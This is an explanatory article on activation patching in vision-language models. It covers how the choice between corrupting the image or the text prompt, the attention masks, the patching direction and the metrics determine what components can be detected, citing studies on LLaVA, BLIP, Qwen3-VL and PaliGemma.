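# Corrupting the image or the text prompt in activation patching of vision-language models

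## Vision-language models and activation patching

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question, and generates text in reply. Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a network a particular answer depends on. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that lead to different answers, copies some internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. The method comes from work on language models, whose only input is text. With a vision-language model, the researcher has to choose whether to change the image or the text, and understanding that choice requires some knowledge of how an image enters the model.

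### From picture to vectors

The models discussed here have a vision encoder, which processes the picture, and a language model, which produces the answer. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) for each. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that is often used in interpretability research, divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide. This gives the 24-by-24 grid of 576 vectors that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. For question answering, BLIP, a slightly older model from Salesforce, divides a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into patches 16 pixels wide. This also gives a 24-by-24 grid, but BLIP adds one vector for the whole picture, for a total of 577.

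The encoder mixes information between patches, so a vector describes more than its own patch. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* that the vectors for the patches covering an object can carry information from outside that object.

The language model, for its part, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. In LLaVA a small connector converts the image vectors to the same length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced LLaVA, used a single learned matrix W for this:

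H = W · Z

Z is the encoder's output, and H is the resulting sequence of visual tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Qwen3-VL, a newer family of open models from Alibaba, merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Before patching a single object, researchers therefore have to work out which tokens cover it.

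### Inside the language model

The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that keeps one vector for every position in the sequence and revises it layer by layer. Researchers call this running series of vectors the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, leaving out normalisation, as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

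where h(i, l) is the state at position i after layer l, a is the contribution of attention and f that of the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer). The MLP layer works on position i alone. Only attention moves information between positions, and it does so through several attention heads running in parallel. In the form used by *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025), one head computes

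head = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d + M) V

The queries Q, keys K and values V are learned projections of the residual stream, and d is their width. The product of queries and keys gives a score for how much information each position should take from each other position. The softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and each position receives a weighted sum of the values. The causal attention mask M removes later positions from the calculation, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

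These contributions all add up in one stream, so a researcher can replace the output of one head in one layer and leave the rest of that layer unchanged.

### Two ways of receiving the image

LLaVA and the Qwen models put the visual tokens into the same sequence as the text. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors enter the context like the embedding of any other token. Self-attention then carries information from the image positions to the text positions. If the image comes first, the causal mask prevents the image positions from attending to the question, so their states are identical whatever the user asks.

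That holds only if the image comes first. Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA with the image randomly before or after the first question, so it helps to check the prompt template before running anything. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) used a template for LLaVA-1.5 that opens the user's turn, inserts the image, asks the question, requests a one-word answer and ends with the marker for the assistant's turn. The model produces its answer from that marker.

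BLIP keeps the image out of the text sequence. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, inserted a cross-attention layer into every block of the text encoder, between self-attention and the MLP layer. In cross-attention, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image, with every layer using the same fixed set of image vectors. For question answering, this encoder processes the question, and a separate decoder generates the answer from the encoder's output. Self-attention in the question encoder has no causal mask, so changing a word in the question can alter the states at every question position, including earlier ones, whereas in LLaVA it alters only the states at its own position and later ones.

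Qwen3-VL falls somewhere between these designs. Its visual tokens sit in the sequence as in LLaVA, but the model also uses a method called DeepStack, which adds image features from intermediate levels of the vision encoder to the image positions at each of the first three layers. This complicates patching because a state copied from an early layer contains both the original visual token and any features added so far. A patch at the first layer is also incomplete, since the next two layers add features from the image in the run being patched.

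How much this matters varies by model. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph and fed the altered version to only one of the two routes, either the first entry or the later additions. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the later additions carried the new colour, compared with 5% when only the first entry did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, the first entry changed 65–74% of the answers and the later additions changed none. At least in those two Qwen models, the additions have little effect on answers about colour when the photograph is clean, though the study found that their effect grows when the picture at the first entry is degraded.

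### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the basic procedure as three passes through the model. Its example uses only text, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the original prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the altered one. A hypothetical example for a vision-language model would use a photograph of a red mug, an otherwise identical photograph of a blue mug, and the question "Is the mug red or blue?"

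1. The clean run. The model processes the red mug and the question, and answers "red". The researcher saves its internal states.
2. The corrupted run. The model processes an altered input, here the blue mug with the same question, and no longer answers "red". The researcher records the logits.
3. The patched run. The model processes the corrupted input again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites its state with the one saved from the clean run. All later layers then compute from the mixture.

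If the answer returns to "red", the state at that location carried information used to produce the answer. The researcher repeats the third pass for each component of interest, such as each attention head, to map their effects. On one consumer graphics card, this took Golovanevsky and colleagues 10 to 12 hours per experiment for BLIP and 90 to 96 hours for LLaVA-1.5.

The model must answer correctly in the clean run, because otherwise patching has no correct answer to restore. This limits which questions a study can use, and its findings apply to questions the model can already answer. BLIP gave exactly the right word on only 16.1% of the questions that Golovanevsky and colleagues built from SVO-Probes, a dataset of captioned scenes, and they patched only on those it got right. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) used only questions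 about colour, where BLIP scored 80%, after the model scored 3% on counting, partly because it writes numbers as digits.

Denoising means copying clean states into the corrupted run. In noising, the researcher copies states from the corrupted run into the clean run and looks for patches that break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two methods are asymmetric. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

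In their toy example, component C yields the right answer only if components A and B both supply the right signal. Denoising just A or just B does nothing, because the other still carries the corrupted signal. Of the three, only C restores the answer when denoised alone. Noising any one of them breaks the answer, so noising each in turn finds the whole circuit. Now suppose C needs only one of the two signals. Noising A alone does no damage, because B still supplies the right signal, while denoising either A or B restores the answer. A researcher who only noises or only denoises can therefore miss parts of a mechanism without any sign of it.

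Denoising can also be misleading because a late component's activation in the clean run already reflects clean input from everything before it. Patching in that activation can fully restore the answer even if the decisive computation happened ten layers earlier.

### Measuring the effect of a patch

Write r for the correct answer and r′ for a chosen wrong one. The simplest measure is the probability restored:

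P(r) in the patched run − P(r) in the corrupted run

The second common measure starts from the logit difference, LD = logit(r) − logit(r′), and again compares the patched run with the corrupted one. Dividing by the distance between the clean and the corrupted run turns it into a restoration score:

restoration score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch left LD unchanged, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored LD to its clean value. Scores can also fall outside this range, and a negative score means that the patch moved the model further from the correct answer. Noising starts from the clean run, so the numerator becomes LD clean − LD patched, and a score of 1 means that the patch lowered LD as much as the full corruption did.

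The numbers below are invented and continue the mug example. For simplicity, the probabilities of "red" and "blue" add up to 1.

| Run | Logit "red" | Logit "blue" | Logit difference | P("red") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (red mug) | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Corrupted (blue mug) | 5.5 | 8.5 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 7.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 6.25 | 7.5 | −1.25 | 0.22 |

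For head A the restoration score is (0.5 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 0.50. For head B it is (−1.25 + 3.0) / 7.0 = 0.25, half as much. With probabilities in the same formula, head A scores 0.62 and head B 0.19, so A looks more than three times as important. The ratio changes because probability depends steeply on the logits when the two answers are about equally likely and hardly at all when one is far more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. When measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

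The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises just as much when the wrong answer's logit falls as when the right answer's logit rises. Head A would also have scored 0.50 if the logit for "red" had stayed at 5.5 and the one for "blue" had dropped to 5.0. Because the corrupted run assigns a high probability to "blue", a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial recovery. Reporting the two logits separately shows which one changed and requires no extra computation.

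Published effects are also measured in different units, so an effect of 0.2 does not mean the same thing in every paper. Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference, Palit and colleagues normalise the probability, and Golovanevsky and colleagues define both of their measures as plain differences, without dividing by the gap.

### The corrupted input and the patched position

In an activation patching experiment, the researcher chooses which input to corrupt and at which positions in the sequence to overwrite activations. These choices are easy to confuse. "Patching the image" could describe either, so the phrase is best avoided.

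Palit and colleagues corrupted the image by multiplying its 577 vectors by random noise, then patched states at the positions of the question's words. They had little choice about where to patch, because BLIP's question encoder has no image positions, and restoring the image encoder's complete output would give the model the clean image again. The experiment still concerns visual information, because the words were the same in both runs, so any difference between the states at the word positions must have come from the image.

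In LLaVA, researchers can choose which positions to patch, and the choice greatly affects the results. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched its attention heads at the word in the question that names the correct answer. The largest average change in logit difference was 0.016, whether they had corrupted the image or the text. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, some heads reached 0.4, about 25 times as much. Much of the heads' contribution evidently passes through the position from which the model generates its answer. Patching only at the answer word misses this contribution and might make the heads seem unimportant for these questions.

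The patched position determines where in the network a researcher looks, and the contrast, which is the pair of inputs that the two runs compare, determines what they can find there. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching locates the parts that process the landmark. If it is the same sentence in Italian, patching locates the parts that process the language, but may not reveal the parts that recall the city, because both runs use them in the same way.

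In a text-only experiment, the researcher can change only the wording of the prompt. In the mug example, the researcher can swap the photograph and keep the question (image corruption), keep the photograph and change words in the question (prompt corruption), or change both in the same run (joint corruption). Each method can stop the model from answering "red", but each holds different things constant between the runs.

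## What each choice of corruption can and cannot detect

Activation patching can detect a component's contribution only if the component's state differs between the clean and corrupted runs. If a head outputs the same vector in both, patching its clean output into the corrupted run changes nothing. The numerator of the restoration score is then LD corrupted − LD corrupted, so the score is 0. Noising gives 0 for the same reason. The score therefore cannot distinguish such a head from one that does nothing, even if the model could not answer without it.

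In a vision-language model, the choice of which input to corrupt determines which components activation patching can detect. Suppose the model is given a photograph of a red mug next to a blue plate, and the question "What colour is the mug?" To corrupt the image, a researcher could repaint the mug green and keep the question. Patching can then detect heads that carry the mug's colour, but not a head that uses only the words to identify the mug as the subject of the question, because the words are the same in both runs. To corrupt the prompt, the researcher could keep the photograph and ask about the plate. Patching can then detect heads that select the object, but not states that only record the colours in the photograph.

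Patching a state gives a nonzero score only if the state differs between the clean and corrupted runs and later layers use that difference. For example, repainting the mug might alter its reflection on the table, which would change the states for that part of the picture without affecting the answer. A score of 0 on a heat map can therefore mean either that the state did not change or that its change did not affect the answer. Comparing the saved states of the two runs before patching shows which is the case.

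### Image positions under a causal mask

In a model like LLaVA, this rule applies to a whole region of the sequence. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order as system prompt, image, question. Suppose that two prompts are the same up to the end of the image and first differ at position k, somewhere in the question. The states at every earlier position i are then identical in both runs:

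1. Before the first layer, h(i, 0) is the same, because the text before k is the same and the vision encoder has processed the same photograph.
2. Suppose that all states before k are the same after layer l−1. The causal mask lets position i read only from positions up to i, so the attention contribution a(i, l) is the same. The MLP layer works on position i alone, so f(i, l) is the same too.
3. The new state h(i, l) is a sum of identical terms. It is therefore the same in both runs, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

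In LLaVA-1.5, corrupting the prompt leaves the activations at all 576 image positions unchanged in every layer, including those of every attention head and MLP layer, so patching there must give 0. The same holds for words before the first change, such as "What colour is the" in the example. Qwen3-VL's DeepStack additions make no difference, since they also come from the unchanged photograph.

A blank area over the image positions is therefore no evidence that the model ignores the image. The model can only get the answer "red" from the picture, yet the positions covering the mug would score 0. The guaranteed zero is also a check on the code, because a score clearly different from 0 at these positions suggests that the researcher has misaligned the two prompts or changed text before the image.

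Prompt corruption can still detect a head that reads from the image if the researcher patches it at a later position. The keys and values at the image positions are the same in both runs, but the query comes from a text position and can change. When the question switches from the mug to the plate, a head at the final position may shift its attention from one to the other. This changes its output, and restoring the output from the original prompt may bring back "red". Under image corruption, the same head could score without shifting its attention, because the values it reads have changed.

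Corrupting the image affects much more of the sequence than corrupting the text. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so repainting one object can alter every visual token, and self-attention can carry the change to every later position. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used identical text with different images. They found that on questions about spatial relations, the difference that determined the answer had moved from the image positions to the question's positions by the middle layers.

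All this depends on the question coming after the image. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, tested both orders in Qwen3-VL by comparing the states at the image positions with those for the image alone. With the question last, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, and they attribute the remaining difference to the system prompt in front of the image. With the question first, the average was 0.86, and similarity fell to 0.62 in the most affected patches. In that order, prompt corruption could produce a score at the image positions.

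Putting the question first for this purpose is a bad idea, though, because it changes the behaviour under study. On NaturalBench, a visual question-answering benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B got every question right in 35.1% of question groups with the question last and 27.0% with the question first. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first. Abhinandan and colleagues also blocked the answer position in Qwen3-VL-8B from attending directly to either the question or the image. With the question last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and blocking the image did not lower it. With the question first, blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points and blocking the question had almost no effect.

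### BLIP, PaliGemma and other designs

BLIP gives a similar result for a different reason. Its image encoder never receives the question, so corrupting the prompt doesn't change any state in that encoder, or the cross-attention keys and values computed from its output. Patching any of these has zero effect. The output of a cross-attention head can still change, because it is computed at a word position and depends on that position's query.

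Image corruption also misses some components in BLIP. The self-attention heads in the first block of the question encoder come before any cross-attention, so they receive only the question text and must all score 0 under image corruption. The cross-attention heads in that block are the first components of the question encoder that can have nonzero scores.

Llama-3.2-Vision also receives the image through dedicated cross-attention layers, according to *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model's image vectors, like BLIP's, do not depend on the question.

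In PaliGemma, an open model from Google, prompt corruption can produce a score at the image positions, unlike in LLaVA, even though the image tokens come before the prompt in both models. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, let image and prompt tokens all attend to one another so that the image tokens could take the task into account, and applied a causal mask only to the answer. Step 2 of the derivation therefore fails, because an image position also reads from the changed words that come after it. The image positions start out the same in both runs but can differ from the first layer onwards.

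Even for PaliGemma, the result depends on how a study supplies the text. *VLM4VLA* (2026), which tests vision-language models as the basis for robot control, feeds PaliGemma the image as unmasked input and the text in the slot normally used for the answer. The text is then under the causal mask, so the image positions can't attend to it. Researchers therefore need to check the attention mask in their own code, because the model's name is not enough to predict where the zeros will fall.

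The table lists states that cannot change and must therefore score 0.

| Model and format | Unchanged by prompt corruption | Unchanged by image corruption |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, image before question | Everything before the first changed word, including all image positions | Text before the image; word embeddings entering the first layer |
| BLIP | Image encoder; cross-attention keys and values in the question encoder | Word embeddings; self-attention in the first block |
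| PaliGemma, prompt unmasked | Vision encoder; visual tokens entering the first layer | Word embeddings entering the first layer |
| PaliGemma, text under the causal mask | Same as LLaVA | Same as LLaVA |

The difference in masks may help explain a result in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026). The study showed models a wrongly coloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour it was in the picture or what colour strawberries usually are. Because the photograph stayed the same, this contrast targeted components that determine whether the model answers from the picture or from memory, rather than components that recognise blue. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT (a successor to LLaVA-1.5), the important heads shifted their attention between image and text tokens. In PaliGemma, the main difference was in the content of the positions the heads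 read from.

One would expect this from the attention masks. If the image positions hold the same content under both questions, a head can pass on more or less of that content only by changing its attention. In PaliGemma, the question can also change the content itself. This explanation is inferred from the architecture, and the three model families differ in other ways.

Where the corrupted input enters the model can also affect how patching effects vary across layers. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, corrupted only the written instruction given to two robot-control models. In one of them, GR00T N1.7, the action-generating module by default reads the instruction's tokens only at every fourth layer. The patching effects in that module rose and fell in step with its cross-attention layers. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link to the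 architecture as a hypothesis because the two models also differ in other ways.

### A toy model with one input corrupted

Many questions need a fact from the image and a fact from the prompt, and an invented model shows what the scores mean in such a case. Head A carries the image fact a (the mug is red), and head B carries the prompt fact b (the question is about the mug). Each is 1 in the clean run and 0 if corrupted. The logit difference is

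LD = a + b + 2ab

In the clean run, the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The last term adds 2 only if both facts are present, because the colour is much more useful when the model has also identified which object the question is about.

| Corruption | a | b | LD corrupted | LD with A restored | LD with B restored | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
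| Prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The two heads have identical roles in the formula, but each experiment shows an effect for only one of them. A researcher who ran only image corruption might conclude that head A alone produces the answer.

The score of 1 for head A is correct as a statement about the two images. But restoring A adds 3 to the logit difference, and 2 of that comes from the term that also needs B. Head B was working throughout, so it receives no credit. Prompt corruption assigns the same 2 points to B. Adding the effects from the two experiments gives 6, which is more than the clean value of 4, so they cannot be read as shares of a total. (With both inputs corrupted, neither head alone could restore those 2 points.)

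Suppose that a later component C reads from both heads and supplies the term 2ab. Its output falls from 2 to 0 under either corruption. Restoring it raises the logit difference from 1 to 3, for a score of 0.67 in both experiments. A component found under both corruptions may therefore combine the two facts. It may also just pass on a finished answer, since a late head that outputs "red" will change whenever the answer does, whichever input is corrupted.

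Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing one input at a time and illustrate why with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Peace", the head's output stays the same, so patching it has no effect, while patching the neuron can have one. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", both outputs change. Comparing the two experiments shows which component depends on which word. In a vision-language model, corrupting the image and the prompt separately can likewise show which components depend on which input.

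### How far apart the two runs are

In the toy model, noising and denoising measure effects of the same size. Under image corruption, copying the corrupted state of head A into the clean run lowers the logit difference by 3 points, from 4 to 1, and denoising restored the same 3 points. The effects match because head B is the same in both runs. In a real network, repainting a mug changes far more than one head, and the two methods can give different results.

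Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that denoising and noising estimate different quantities. For a component M and an output measure Y, such as the logit difference:

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with clean M) − Y(corrupted run)

noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with corrupted M)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

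Both methods swap M's state, but the rest of the network processes the corrupted input in one and the clean input in the other. The residual stream and the other heads in M's layer always carry some information around M. Later layers combine this information nonlinearly with M's output. The interaction measures how much M's effect depends on the information carried around it.

Its size has an upper limit:

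|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · c

δM is the change in M's output between the two runs, and δB is the change in the bypass. The factor c is the greatest curvature of the remaining computation between the runs, where curvature measures how far that computation departs from simple addition. If M does not change, the interaction and both effects are 0, in line with the rule that unchanged states get no credit. The interaction is also 0 if the bypass does not change, as for head A under image corruption, or if the remaining computation only adds its inputs, however far apart the runs are.

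To measure the practical consequences, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, once by noising and once by denoising. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The table includes two versions of a task in which the model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

| Task | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
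|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switched between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Completing with the right name | Names swapped | 0.919 |
| Giving a later year than the one in the prompt | Last two digits of the year replaced with 01 | 0.513 |
| Completing with the right name | All names replaced, so that none is repeated | 0.509 |

In larger models, the correlations for the last two contrasts were even lower, down to 0.15 for the names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the years in GPT-2 XL. Vaidyanathan and colleagues link this pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. The number of altered words seems to be a poor guide, since the year task changes only two digits. The limit depends on how far the internal states move and how nonlinear the later layers are.

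Denoising and noising can give very different results for individual heads. With all names replaced, the head L9.H9, which copies the correct name to the output, ranked first under denoising, with an effect of 2.575, but twelfth under noising, with an effect of 0.294. L5.H5, one of the heads that help to detect a repeated name, had a larger effect under noising (1.082) than under denoising (0.020).

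A smaller change makes the two rankings agree, but it can also hide components. Noising ranked L5.H5 second when all the names were replaced, but when the names were only swapped, L5.H5 and three similar heads fell outside the top 26. Swapping keeps one name repeated, so both prompts contain the repetition that these heads help to detect. Finding such heads requires the larger change, which makes the ranking depend more on the direction of patching.

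All of these measurements come from language models processing text, so applying them to images is an inference. That inference matters most for pairs of natural photographs. Golovanevsky and colleagues paired photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass, and acknowledge that the backgrounds can vary too. They argue that this does little harm because image encoders recognise objects in many settings and only the picture's meaning needs to be controlled.

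That argument is about whether the model still recognises the object. The limit on the interaction depends on how far the internal states move, and a second photograph with different light, framing and grass can change every visual token and everything computed from them. The interaction may therefore be large, in which case denoising and noising could produce quite different lists of heads from the same photographs. Background differences that influence the answer could also make heads seem important when they have nothing to do with the puppy or the goat. Editing one photograph so that only the intended property changes should reduce both problems.

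Image and prompt corruption are also harder to compare because they can differ in size. Replacing a photograph can alter hundreds of visual tokens, whereas corrupting the prompt may replace only a word or two. If a head scores highly under only one of them, the cause may be the modality or the size of the change. Researchers can check by measuring how far each corruption moves the states at the patched component and in the residual stream. They can also patch in both directions, which takes one more patched run per component and gives the interaction directly.

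## Corrupting the text prompt

Researchers corrupted text in language models before they began patching vision-language models, and by 2023 they had two common methods. Gaussian-noise corruption adds random numbers to the embeddings of chosen words (the vectors that enter the first layer). Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to argue that GPT models recall facts in their early and middle MLP layers. Symmetric token replacement (STR) swaps the chosen words for related ones with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Different research groups used different methods, so Zhang and Nanda applied both to the same prompts to find out how much the findings depended on the method.

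### Noise compared with word replacement

They used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings and compared the results on five tasks.

| Task | Model | Prompts | Noise compared with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | GPT-2 XL | 145 pairs | Noise gave a peak around MLP layer 16 that was 2–5 times as high |
| Completing with the right name | GPT-2 small | 500 | Overlapping but different sets of heads |
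| Arithmetic | GPT-J | 200, minus those answered wrongly | Replacement gave sharper peaks for addition and subtraction, by up to 4 times |
| Completing Python documentation | A 4-layer model | 200 | Same two leading heads, but noise added several others |
| Giving a later year | GPT-2 small | 300 | Mostly different heads |

Noise produced a higher peak than replacement for facts, replacement produced the higher peak for addition and subtraction, and the two peaks were nearly equal for multiplication. Because the direction of the difference varies by task, a researcher can't correct a result obtained with noise by scaling it up or down.

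Earlier work had identified the heads involved in the name task (the sentence about John, Mary and the milk), so Zhang and Nanda could compare their results with it. When they measured effects by probability, they detected the name-copying head L9.H9 with replacement but not with noise. Noise also made L0.H10 look harmful, although earlier work had found that this head helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice.

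A rough calculation suggests why noise has such side effects. In training, every text position starts from a vector in the model's embedding table. If these vectors have d coordinates, each with standard deviation σ, two random words lie about σ√(2d) apart. Noise with standard deviation 3σ moves a word by about 3σ√d, roughly twice that distance. The noised embedding is then about √10, or 3.2, times as far from the average embedding as a typical word is. The layers were not trained on such vectors, so noise may disrupt mechanisms unrelated to the missing word.

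Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in the heads that copy names. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the pattern stayed the same but with the two names swapped. When they added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally steer the copying heads recovered the whole logit difference after replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

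Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that findings based on noise are illusory. They recommend replacing words wherever possible and considering noise when the tokens cannot be aligned or no similar word exists. Replacement also provides a natural wrong answer for the logit difference, such as "Rome" when the replacement is the Colosseum. Noise does not, so they had to use the wrong answer from the replacement prompt.

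### Three ways to change a visual question

The results also depend on which words are replaced. In the name task, changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three main name-copying heads. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" to unrelated names revealed all three, but none of the heads that steer them. Studies of vision-language models have changed at least three different parts of the question.

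Golovanevsky and colleagues corrupted the text prompt by changing the answer options. Their questions offer two choices, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" They replaced both with wrong options from another sample, each with the same token length as the original. For a happy face, the corrupted question might offer "sad" and "scared". This removes the correct answer from the prompt, although the picture still shows a happy face.

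They used 500 questions per task. The right option came before "or" in 250 of them and after it in the other 250, which balances out any preference for the first or second option. The wrong option in the clean question had to be clearly wrong, so they paired emotions from opposing groups (positive, negative and neutral).

This method has two side effects. First, neither option in the corrupted prompt is correct, so the combination of question and picture is probably unusual, even though the words are ordinary. Zhang and Nanda's replacements were as typical of their task as the clean prompts. Second, the logit difference between "happy" and "angry" may stay positive, because the corrupted prompt mentions neither word and the picture still shows a happy face. Swapping in an angry face should push the difference well below zero. The gap between clean and corrupted runs is then larger for image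 corruption, which matters because Golovanevsky and colleagues do not divide their effects by this gap.

Another approach is to change the words that refer to the picture. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) gave a model a picture of the Space Needle and asked "Which city is this building located in?" They then replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model could answer from memory without using the picture.

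Researchers can also change the type of question. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) contrasts "What color is this strawberry?" with "What color are most strawberries?" Lietzow and colleagues used a similar pair, with "here" and "usually", on 469 pictures of recoloured objects. The swap keeps the object and the picture the same but removes the instruction to answer from the picture.

Both questions have a correct answer, so either run can serve as the clean one. However, only objects for which a model answers both questions correctly can be used, and models often get the "usually" question wrong. When the picture showed the wrong colour, the five models tested by Lietzow and colleagues gave the usual colour only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time. Lietzow and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may partly reflect how models process the two wordings, as well as how models choose between picture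 and memory.

| Part changed | Example | What the change removes | Answer to the corrupted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | "happy or angry" becomes "sad or scared" | The answer word | Neither option is right |
| Words pointing at the picture | "this building" becomes "Taj Mahal" | The need to look at the picture | Agra |
| Question type | "this strawberry here" becomes "a strawberry usually" | The instruction to use the picture | Red, even if the picture shows a blue one |

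### Tracing facts with replaced words

Basu and colleagues studied where LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, retrieve the facts they need to answer questions about pictures. Their dataset, VQA-Constraints, marks the "visual constraint" in each question, meaning the words that refer to something in the picture, such as "this building" or "this director". They marked 100 examples per source by hand, had GPT-4 mark most of the others, and then checked and corrected its annotations.

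They report 9,700 questions with only a visual constraint, but the parts they list add up to 7,700: 5,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,500 about film directors and 1,200 about well-known people, places and organisations. Another 650 questions add a condition in the text, such as the year in "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006?"

The researchers first added noise to every visual token (576 in LLaVA, 729 in Phi-2) and to the words of the visual constraint. Restoring clean activations, even in ten layers at once, then failed to recover the answer. In a talk, *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models* (2024), they suggested that too many tokens were noisy, since experiments on language models usually add noise to only two to four. This is plausible, because patching one word leaves hundreds of image positions noisy, and later layers still read from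 them.

Adding noise to visual tokens sometimes works, however. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* added noise of three standard deviations to every visual token and left the text unchanged. The noise reduced accuracy to chance, but patching still identified components that carried visual information. Basu and colleagues may have had more trouble because they also corrupted the words that refer to the picture, though the models and tasks differed too.

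Replacing the words avoids most of this damage, since LLaVA's image positions stay clean, but it can still have a large effect. When Basu and colleagues replaced "This place" with "Paris city" in the prompt for a photograph of Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, the probability of "Antarctica" fell from 0.86 to 0.003.

They then copied the clean outputs of MLP or attention layers into the corrupted run and measured how much the probability of the original answer rose. In LLaVA-7B, the MLP layers with large effects at the visual constraint were 1 to 4. For comparison, they tested Vicuna-7B, the language model LLaVA is built on, with the name in the text instead of a picture, and found that the important layers were 4 to 7. Restoring a single layer was enough in LLaVA, but five had to be restored at once in Vicuna. In their example, the highest restored probability was 0.86 for LLaVA and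 0.39 for Vicuna.

Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA retrieves facts from earlier layers than Vicuna and uses less of its stored memory. For questions with an added text condition, they had to restore at least six layers, spread over the early and middle parts of the network. They also measured attention and found that information from the image reached the visual constraint mainly in the first attention layer, from roughly the last 36 visual tokens. Layers 16 and 17 passed the most information to the end of the question.

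The different window sizes make the two models harder to compare. Restoring five layers together obscures where an effect occurs and can also inflate its size. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several MLP layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.

### The editing test

To test their conclusion, Basu and colleagues edited one early MLP layer to correct wrong answers. Each MLP layer ends in a matrix W. Let k be the vector that enters W at the last token of the visual constraint. They first searched for an output vector z that would make the model give the correct answer, and then changed W so that k would produce z. Their formula can be rearranged as

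W_new = W_old + (z − W_old k) kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

where λ is a small constant, 0.01 in their tests, that limits the change. If ‖k‖² is much larger than λ, the new matrix turns k almost exactly into z.

They tried this on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was still 0.76 when they reworded the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. For facts about rare landmarks, the edited model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.83, and accuracy on other questions fell by a similar amount. Layer 2 worked best of the early layers they tried.

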